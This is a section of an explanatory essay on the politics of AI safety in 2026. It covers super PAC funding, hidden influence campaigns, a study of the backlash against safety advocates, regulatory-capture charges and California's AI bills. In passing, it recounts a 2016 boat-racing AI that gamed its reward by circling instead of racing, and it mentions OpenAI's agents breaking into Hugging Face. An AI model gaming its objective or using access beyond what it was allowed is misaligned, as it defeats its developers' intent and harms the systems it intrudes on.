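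Much of the rest is anonymous. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to its super PACs. Anthropic's gift could not be used for this, so the money must have come from others. This is awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". That may be true, but OpenAI's question about who is really paying is fair in this case.

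Not all of the safety side's political money comes from people connected to Anthropic. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October 2026. The donors included Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI employee with no obvious reason to help Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million.

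### Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports a single federal framework for AI that would override stronger state laws. It channels money through one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network raised $80.8 million. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $25 million in August 2025 and another $25 million in February 2026. The Brockmans gave $25 million in September 2025. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

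Leading the Future claims to have raised much more. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money that donors promised but never gave, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections. But Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who complained about "the doomers" in April 2026, helped found the super PAC, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The article also reports that Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, that Conway regretted giving anything, and that the super PAC received no new donations in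 the third quarter of 2026.

The network spent its largest sum, $8.2 million, opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Public First's Democratic super PAC spent $13.2 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that this race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries.

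Voters often couldn't tell from the advertisements that the election had anything to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One promoted a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Donors like Andreessen have attacked AI safety advocates elsewhere, but these advertisements were meant to elect friendly politicians with whatever argument would work locally.

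The super PAC Leading the Future names its donors but has made it hard to see whom it pays. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, reports that the group sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Innovation Council Action is more secretive. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, runs it. In March 2026 it announced a $100 million campaign to promote the administration's AI agenda in the midterms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reported that Budowich did not plan to name the donors. The group also developed a scorecard that ranks lawmakers by how closely they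 follow Trump on AI. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found since-deleted web pages in which the group called concerns about AI safety and job losses "hoaxes", months before Trump used the same word for fears about AI.

Meta has its own super PAC, which focuses on state races and expected to spend about $65 million, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*.

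| Who paid | Who received it | Sum | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | FLI | $45.2 million | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million, not for elections | February and July 2026 |
| Amodei and five colleagues | Public First super PAC | $3.2 million | May and June 2026 |
| Undisclosed donors | Public First's super PACs | At least $5.5 million | Early 2026 |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million | August 2025 and February 2026 |
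| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Undisclosed donors | Innovation Council Action | Unknown, with $100 million of spending planned | 2026 |

Safety advocates also have substantial funding. The $48 million in Curi's count is more than the $37.6 million that Citation Needed records Leading the Future's network as spending, although the two figures cover different periods and leave out Meta and Innovation Council Action. The line between "the industry" and "its critics" is also blurred. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political giving by AI companies and a few wealthy individuals, including Anthropic's donations.

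### Undisclosed campaigns

Some political money pays for messages whose sponsor readers can't see. The clearest case is a pair of feuding X accounts that Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston traced to a single advocacy group. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* cites reporting by Lorenz and others for a more serious allegation, that Leading the Future funded fake accounts that posed as its opponents and called for violence. If the allegation is true, violent posts can't be taken as evidence of what doomers are like without checking who wrote them.

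The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, carelessly describes the super PAC as "funded by OpenAI and Palantir". The filings show donations from Brockman personally and from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. People who say that Anthropic pays for Public First's election advertisements make the same kind of mistake.

In January 2026, Johnston noticed that more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, had posted suspiciously similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), Johnston asked whether someone was paying them. The near-identical wording is good evidence that they shared a script, but they might have used it without being paid, to please political allies.

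Safety advocates also pay for online attention. ControlAI, for example, pays YouTube creators. This is objectionable mainly if viewers can't tell who is paying.

### Johnston's analysis of the September backlash

Johnston later tried to find out who was behind the attacks on safety advocates that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He published the results as *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) in the newsletter Model Republic on September 25. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. In one, posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and in another they connected AI safety with the "woke left". In a third they criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and in a fourth they argued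 that existing liability laws made new regulation unnecessary.

These arguments were old, but the use of each one spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay on pacing, published four days later, also contributed, particularly to the interest in METR. He traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives. They included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts. Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

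Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he runs The Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed, and has criticised the company for years. But he acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk and that they deserve scepticism. He also names frequent posters with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few people on the left who dismiss fears about safety as industry hype.

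A more serious limitation is that he looked for accounts that were pushing the narrative, so the study can't show what share of all the critics had industry ties. Suppose 1,000 people attacked Coxon and 30 of them worked for the industry. If those 30 posted all day because it was their job, a search for the most active accounts would find nearly all of them and miss most of the other 970. The backlash would look like an industry operation even though 97% of the critics had no connection to the industry.

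The spike doesn't show coordination either. Johnston reports that Coxon's thread had 173 million views, so almost any argument about AI safety would have become more common that week. Posts defending Coxon must have increased sharply too. Parker Thayer's argument from how quickly Coxon's posts spread has the same weakness.

The account names are the most useful part of the study. Accounts belonging to Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz posted publicly, so anyone can check that they took part. To find out how much these accounts mattered, a researcher would need a random sample of posts about Coxon and a way to measure how many people first saw each argument through an industry account. Contracts or messages arranging the posts would settle whether anyone coordinated them.

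### When does funding bear on the truth?

Learning who pays someone can tell you how much to trust their word. A simple calculation shows how much difference it can make.

Suppose you think a claim about AI is 50% likely to be true, and then an independent expert endorses it. The expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Out of 100 such claims, the expert would endorse 40 of the 50 true ones and 10 of the 50 false ones. So 40 of the 50 endorsed claims would be true, and you should now be 80% confident.

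A paid advocate who endorses 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones would endorse 47.5 true claims and 45 false ones out of the same 100. After hearing this advocate endorse a claim, you should be 47.5 ÷ 92.5, or about 51%, confident that it is true. That is barely above the 50% you started with, because the advocate endorses false claims almost as often as true ones.

If you first took the advocate for an independent expert, learning that a company paid them should lower your confidence in the claim from 80% to 51%. It would be a mistake to conclude from the payment that the claim is probably false, unless the advocate endorses false claims more often than true ones.

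The advocate's silence would be more informative than an endorsement. An advocate who endorses 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones stays silent on 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so silence lowers a claim's probability from 50% to 5 ÷ 15, or about 33%. Similarly, people paid attention when Evan Hubinger backed Coxon partly because his job at Anthropic gave him a reason to say the opposite.

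Nobody knows the real percentages for anyone in this dispute. A researcher on a Coefficient Giving grant and an economist at Andreessen Horowitz are both probably somewhere between the expert and the advocate. But the adjustment goes in the same direction for both, so a reader who discounts only one of them is taking sides.

The calculation also applies only when you have to take someone's word. For example, Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood's funder has close ties to Anthropic, and the agents belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so a suspicious reader has grounds for checking the work. But OpenAI has its own records of what its agents did and can show where Redwood got something wrong. If the records match Redwood's account, the source of the grant no longer matters. The same goes for a mathematical proof, or for an experiment that a sceptic can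 repeat.

### Buying an opinion and funding one

Donors in this dispute much more often find people who already hold a view and pay them to express it full-time than pay people to say something they don't believe. The two practices have different effects.

Suppose 50 of 100 AI researchers are worried about extinction and the other 50 are not. A donor pays 20 of the worried ones to write articles and talk to journalists. Nobody has changed their mind or said anything insincere, but the public now hears mostly from worried researchers and may think nearly all researchers are worried. The funding doesn't make the 20 liars, but they aren't a fair sample of the field, so a survey of all 100 would be a much better guide to what researchers believe.

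Most of the large donors on both sides seem to have funded views that already existed. Andreessen published his essay praising AI two years before his first $12.5 million went to Leading the Future. Cohen told Transformer that he gave to Public First because he was worried about the AI industry's political spending, and that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular". Their money can still change which politicians win and which arguments voters hear most often, which is reason enough to want the donors' names published.

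Buterin's donation to FLI shows that a donor may have little influence over the group he funds. In 2021 he gave FLI the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, expecting it to raise between $10 million and $25 million. FLI sold it for around $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. Buterin has since said that he is no longer closely aligned with FLI because it moved from a broad concern with existential risks towards cultural and political advocacy about AI, but FLI has continued that advocacy.

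## Are warnings about AI a way to win favourable regulation?

Lab leaders who warn about AI would gain from some of the rules they want, but the best-known AI safety bills are poor evidence that they exaggerate the danger to win such rules. Those bills put most of their costs on the largest labs, most of which opposed the bills or declined to support them. The accusation is stronger where Anthropic has asked for limits on Chinese competitors, because those limits would hurt its rivals far more than they would hurt Anthropic.

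A lab's stake in AI law is obvious without tracing any payments, so the dispute is about whether that stake explains its warnings. People who make this charge disagree about what the labs hope to gain. LeCun and Sacks said it was protection from competitors, Altman said influence over who may use AI, and Huang said relief from existing laws. Some critics on the left think the labs benefit because talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

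### LeCun's charge in 2023

In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of lobbying through fear. He argued that frightened governments would regulate open-source AI out of existence, leaving a few companies on the US West Coast and in China in control of the technology. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that Hassabis denied seeking "regulatory capture". He said he worried about misinformation and misuse as well as loss of control, and wanted to discuss loss of control before it became urgent.

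The best evidence for LeCun's theory came from Altman, who had told a US Senate subcommittee that May that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing is a common way to keep competitors out. But OpenAI also said that month that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without a licence. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) described technology leaders as calling for regulation while lobbying to make the rules work in their favour, though they didn't all want the same rules. Meta also lobbied in its own interest, since the rules could affect its open models.

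Governments have not regulated open models out of existence. In July 2026 Microsoft organised a public letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia and, later, OpenAI. At least one of the labs LeCun had accused of wanting to ban open models was by then publicly defending them. OpenAI may have changed its mind, so the letter is weak evidence of what Altman wanted in 2023.

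### Sacks against Clark and Amodei

The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic began with a speech that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, gave at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature".

Clark (2025) published the speech on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. In it, he gave the example of an AI that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The AI earned points by hitting targets, so instead of finishing the race it drove its boat in circles, repeatedly catching fire, to hit the same target over and over. Clark feared that much more capable systems would also pursue goals their makers hadn't intended. He also worried because AI had begun to write parts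 of the software that developers use to build its successors.

Sacks replied on X the next day. Besides accusing Anthropic of a capture strategy, he called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

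The speech gives Sacks only a little support. Clark did want public worry to shape policy. He said the best chance of getting AI right was to tell many more people what the labs were worried about, and that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could call that a plan to use fear. But Clark asked the public to make AI companies, including his own, publish information about jobs, mental health and the safety of their systems, and he didn't ask for a licence or any other rule that would keep competitors out.

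Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. He also warned that without sensible rules, AI might face the kind of restrictive regulation that he thought had hurt the nuclear industry.

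A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". Tens of thousands of them used its models. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to hurt start-ups in general. It is a weaker answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to keep out the few that might build a rival to Claude, because a company can depend on its customers and still dislike new competitors.

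The people taking sides had their own interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists tend to do better when start-ups face fewer rules. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that he said had invested in it. Musk, who endorsed Sacks, runs a competing lab.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. The investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's *All-In* podcast that Amodei had told people Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks then repeated his accusation of regulatory capture and warned that an AI regulator would make companies queue for approval, like drivers at a US licensing office.

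Amodei replied that whether regulation helps big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the frontier labs and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn took Amodei's side, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Kahn admitted that big chains probably find those rules easier to follow, but thought the public was still better off with them.

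### Huang's "ulterior reasons"

Huang had been criticising AI's critics before September 2026. On the No Priors podcast, he complained that people had "painted a doomer narrative" and suggested they did not have society's interests at heart, according to Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'*. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that he urged Washington in July 2026 not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy.

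On September 10, two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Companies that sell protection do benefit when people are afraid of being hacked. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, so people had a reason to talk about security even if no company had a product to launch.

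Huang went further in a television interview broadcast on September 20, saying the warnings made no sense to him coming from the people building AI (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He inferred an ulterior motive from this, then admitted, "I don't know what their motives are." His failure to understand the lab leaders is weak evidence against them, especially since they have explained themselves at length. Amodei says openly that he builds a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway, though that may be a bad argument.

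In the same interview, Huang suggested a possible motive, saying of the lab leaders, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He doesn't name a law in the quoted remarks, but antitrust law is the most likely one. It generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei's pacing proposal depends on competing labs agreeing to limit how fast they improve their models. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

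Huang therefore has a point, because if the government let the labs coordinate, they could in principle use the permission to spend less on research and keep their prices high. A regulator could guard against this by limiting the permission to safety measures and monitoring the labs' discussions. Amodei's first step, opening each lab to outside evaluators, would also be strange for someone who only wanted a cartel.

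Nvidia would probably lose money from a slowdown, since labs that train fewer models need fewer chips. Anthropic has also pressed for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) argued that everyone who opposed a ban on Chinese models had a business interest in doing so, and that Nvidia stood to make a lot of money from open-source AI. Huang may still be right about antitrust, but his motives are at least as open to question as Amodei's.

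On *The Ezra Klein Show* three days later, Huang said Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing societal collapse was "not grounded on science" and that doomers' track record was "literally horrible". Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". Huang was right that nobody can calculate the figure, but he also hadn't calculated the "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 that he had just given CBS.

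Huang's advice to the labs was less consistent than his opinion of their leaders. When President Trump phoned him on stage to call fear of AI a hoax, Huang did not use the word himself. He also said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). Dina thought he had abandoned this advice when he told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can. But in the full interview Huang added "but not faster than we should", which is close to what Amodei wanted. The two disagree about whether the labs are already going faster than they should, and about who should decide.

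### Marketing and distraction

Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an April 2026 podcast episode in which he appeared with Greg Brockman. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, made a similar accusation in a memo to staff that month, writing that Anthropic was appealing to fear and to the belief that only a "small group of elites" should be in charge of AI. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that she expected OpenAI's "positive message" to win over time.

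The marketing charge rests on the idea that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be good enough to do office work. A company could profit from that impression, but Dresser, whose job was to sell AI, evidently thought optimism would sell better. Baker also thought Amodei's warnings were making business harder for AI companies. Fear may help Anthropic while hurting other AI companies, but Altman would need evidence from customers to show this, such as businesses that chose Claude because of the warnings. Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't show it, because Kahn attributes much of that growth to demand for its coding tools.

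The complaint from the left is that these warnings divert attention from AI's existing harms. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because the lab leaders called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Lennard declines to guess whether the executives believe their warnings, which could be convenient even if every executive is sincere.

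In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about it, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators may behave differently, because their time is limited and a month spent on superintelligence leaves a committee less time for data centres. To show that warnings about extinction distract legislators, a critic could look for bills on present harms that lost their hearings or sponsors after a wave of such warnings.

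### What lab leaders said before they had labs

In October 2026 Alexander argued that all the stories about a corporate plot were "clearly false". His best evidence is that Amodei discussed AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, in a conversation whose record runs to 62 pages. At the time, Amodei did not work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

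Amodei's interest in coordination is also older than Anthropic. In a 2017 podcast interview, while working at OpenAI, he worried that AI companies would neglect safety in a race and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. The 2026 pacing proposal looks much like the plan Hedley described nine years earlier, so Amodei probably didn't think of it to protect Anthropic's lead.

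Altman's history also supports Alexander, though less strongly. His 2015 warning about superhuman AI came months before he helped found OpenAI, but he was already a prominent technology investor. He has been less consistent about regulation. Hong notes that Altman argued that regulation would hinder AI companies before he joined the call for a slowdown.

Alexander also argues that experts with no stake in the labs are just as worried. Surveys of AI researchers broadly support him, though academics are more sceptical than lab employees about an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Cases like his make it more believable that executives who express the same fear are sincere, but they don't prove it.

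All this is strong evidence against the idea that lab leaders made up the danger once they had something to sell, but it doesn't show that their policy proposals are disinterested. A chief executive who fears extinction could support a disclosure law, a licence, an export ban or a slowdown, and might be most easily persuaded by whichever suits the company. Alexander's evidence is about what the leaders believe, so he is too quick to dismiss the capture charge altogether. Testing the rest of the charge requires looking at the rules they supported.

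### Which labs backed the bills?

*Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, said tougher regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. If so, the largest labs should generally have welcomed such regulation, since it would protect them, but most didn't.

California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit penalties where no harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, although xAI would have had to comply.

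The next year Anthropic was the only major lab to support the milder SB 53, Nolan reports. OpenAI did not say it could "live with" the bill until after it had passed, according to The Decoder. The labs also differed over federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A proposal in Congress would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Amodei objected that it offered no federal rules to replace them, though he said he would prefer one national standard to differing state laws.

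| Lab | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal limits on state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Supported | Opposed the ten-year block, but wanted a national standard |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not support | Asked for relief from state rules |
| Google | Opposed | Did not support | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not support | Supported |

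If SB 1047 had favoured established labs, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had as much reason as Anthropic to want it. Anthropic might still have gained more than the others, because it sells itself as the careful lab and a law that makes everyone publish safety plans draws attention to that strength. But benefiting when customers can compare safety records is much less sinister than shutting out competitors. Anthropic's request to drop the new agency is also hard to explain as regulatory capture, because a company trying to capture a regulator would want one to exist.

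OpenAI's record supports a different complaint, that the company speaks about danger in general but resists specific laws. Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing in 2023, the company fought SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules. That looks more like resisting regulation than using fear to get it. People who accept this complaint would want legislators to hold Altman to what he said in 2023, rather than pass fewer AI laws, as those who think he is using fear to get regulation would want. The White House request also gives some support to Huang's claim that lab leaders want relief from the law, at least in Altman's case.

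### Who would pay under SB 53?

One of SB 53's two size thresholds is for computing power. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to run without interruption for 116 days to do that many. A start-up that builds an app on top of Claude falls far below this threshold.

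The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the bill's fines of up to $1 million per violation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported this exemption for smaller developers to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it.

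He slightly exaggerated when he said that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold still has to publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. But a new lab with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue would avoid the law's strictest requirements. Such labs could become some of Anthropic's most dangerous competitors, so a company trying to keep newcomers out would hardly have suggested a revenue threshold.

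The law could still favour the biggest companies over those just above its revenue threshold. Suppose compliance cost $10 million a year. Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of about $7 billion when Amodei wrote his statement, would have spent roughly 0.14% of its revenue, while a lab with $600 million would have spent 1.7%. The true cost is probably much lower, because the law mainly requires documents, and several large labs were already publishing similar ones. The difference would matter more under a law that required expensive tests before every release.

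Sacks's claim that Anthropic was hurting start-ups is stronger when applied to the company's opposition to pre-emption. Other state AI laws, such as those on hiring software, can apply to small companies, and a start-up that sells across the country may have to follow several of them. Anthropic helped keep such laws possible by opposing the ten-year block, but it was hardly "principally responsible" for them, since the Senate rejected the block by 99 votes to 1.

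### Where Anthropic would gain

Anthropic's proposals on China fit the charge of regulatory capture better. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, tighter controls on chips, and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he blamed chips and distillation for helping China develop powerful open-weight models, but did not support a blanket ban.

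Chinese open-weight models are cheap competitors to Claude. If American businesses lost access to them, or if the models stopped improving, some of those businesses would probably pay Anthropic instead. The restrictions on chips and distillation would also do Anthropic very little harm, because it can still buy chips and doesn't need to copy a Chinese model. This commercial interest is a reason to give Amodei's word less weight on this subject and to look harder at the evidence he offers about the danger.

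Some evidence suggests that Amodei is sincere. He wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to stop selling to companies under Chinese control, and that this had cost it significant revenue. He has also said he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models". Anthropic's response to a rule that protected open models and still dealt with the risks he describes would help show whether he means it. Such a rule could, for example, require tests only for the most capable models and cover the costs for small developers. If Anthropic opposed it without giving a safety reason, the charge of regulatory capture would become much more convincing.

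### Would a ban help the labs?

The capture charge fits halt advocates badly. The permanent ban that StopAI wants would leave Anthropic and OpenAI without a product.

The proposals from MIRI and PauseAI would leave much existing AI in use. If a treaty stopped companies from training more powerful models, the lab with the best model at the time could keep selling it without worrying that a rival would build a better one, which a cynic could see as an advantage for that lab.

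It would be a poor bargain, though. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August. The valuation was about 15 times that revenue, so investors were paying mostly for expected growth, much of which depends on better models. Competitors below the treaty's limit would also keep improving and cut their prices. This may be why no frontier lab has asked for the kind of treaty MIRI wants.

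### Can sincere campaigners still serve the labs?

In 2023 LeCun told Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had no companies to protect, that their "fear-mongering" was giving ammunition to corporate lobbyists, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. Under this version of the argument, the campaigners can be sincere. In Yandle's terms, they are the Baptists, who support regulation on moral grounds, and the labs are the bootleggers, who profit from it.

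Warnings about AI could lead to regulation that favours the labs if legislators seek a compromise. Campaigners might frighten the public and demand a halt, which legislators would consider too drastic. Lab lobbyists could then propose a milder measure, a licence that only a large company can afford, and the campaigners might accept it as better than nothing. The labs would end up with fewer competitors, even if everyone except perhaps the lobbyists had been sincere.

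To show that warnings about AI had won a lab favourable regulation, a critic would need to find a rule that keeps competitors out and trace how it got into the law. Drafts and lobbying records could show whether the lab had proposed the rule and used campaigners' warnings to argue for it. It would also help to check whether fewer new companies were training advanced models after the rule than before it, and fewer than in places without it.

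SB 53 is an obvious test case, since Encode campaigned for it and Anthropic supported it. Amodei has said that one of Anthropic's contributions was an early version of the exemption for companies with less revenue. Such an exemption spares smaller competitors from the rules, whereas the bootleggers in Yandle's theory supported Sunday closing laws because those laws shut down their competitors.

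## Did the attacks change public opinion?

The attacks on AI's critics do not seem to have made Americans much less worried about AI. After leaders of the frontier labs came under attack in September 2026, most people still told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, and most thought it was developing too fast. One pollster found Republicans warming to AI between September and October. The attacks may have contributed to that, but too much else happened in the same few weeks to isolate their effect.

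### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from an experiment. Researchers could show all participants the same warning, such as Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic, then show half of them, chosen at random, a reply that calls him a doomer or asks who paid him. If the two groups' opinions then differed by more than chance could explain, the reply would be the cause. Researchers could also test the label, the attack on motives and the attack on funding in separate groups to see which most weakened the warning's effect.

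Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how the word "doomer", or charges about who funds AI's critics, affect public opinion. Severin Field came fairly close in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where AI experts read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. But Field was comparing arguments for taking AI safety seriously, and none of the passages attacked the people who make those arguments.

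Pollsters could also provide evidence by interviewing the same people before and after the attacks and asking which attacks they had seen. If concern fell among people who had seen Trump call the danger a hoax but held steady among similar people who hadn't, his attack would be a plausible cause. No major poll in 2026 seems to have used this method.

### Attacks on scientists

People trust a scientific claim less when they learn the scientist has a financial interest in it. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested this on 439 US college students, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states. Participants read short scientific claims and rated each on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". In one claim, a Dr Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers.

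Some participants saw only the claim, while others also read a criticism, for example that Martinez's study had no control group, or that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years. The table shows how far support for the claims fell after each kind of criticism. The number in brackets is the effect size, the fall divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied).

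| Criticism | Fall among students | Fall among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study was flawed | 0.63 points (0.44) | 0.57 points (0.39) |
| The scientist fabricated data for this research | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist fabricated data in earlier work | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
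| Colleagues thought the scientist was sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The last two effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the study itself, although a consulting fee, unlike a missing control group, is only a reason to check the research.

This suggests that the funding charge could work against AI's critics, but probably less well than it did against Martinez. Barnes and colleagues used invented or obscure claims so that participants would have no firm opinions about them, but many Americans already have opinions about AI. Also, nobody in the experiment disputed the consulting fee, whereas Encode publicly denied that Musk funded it.

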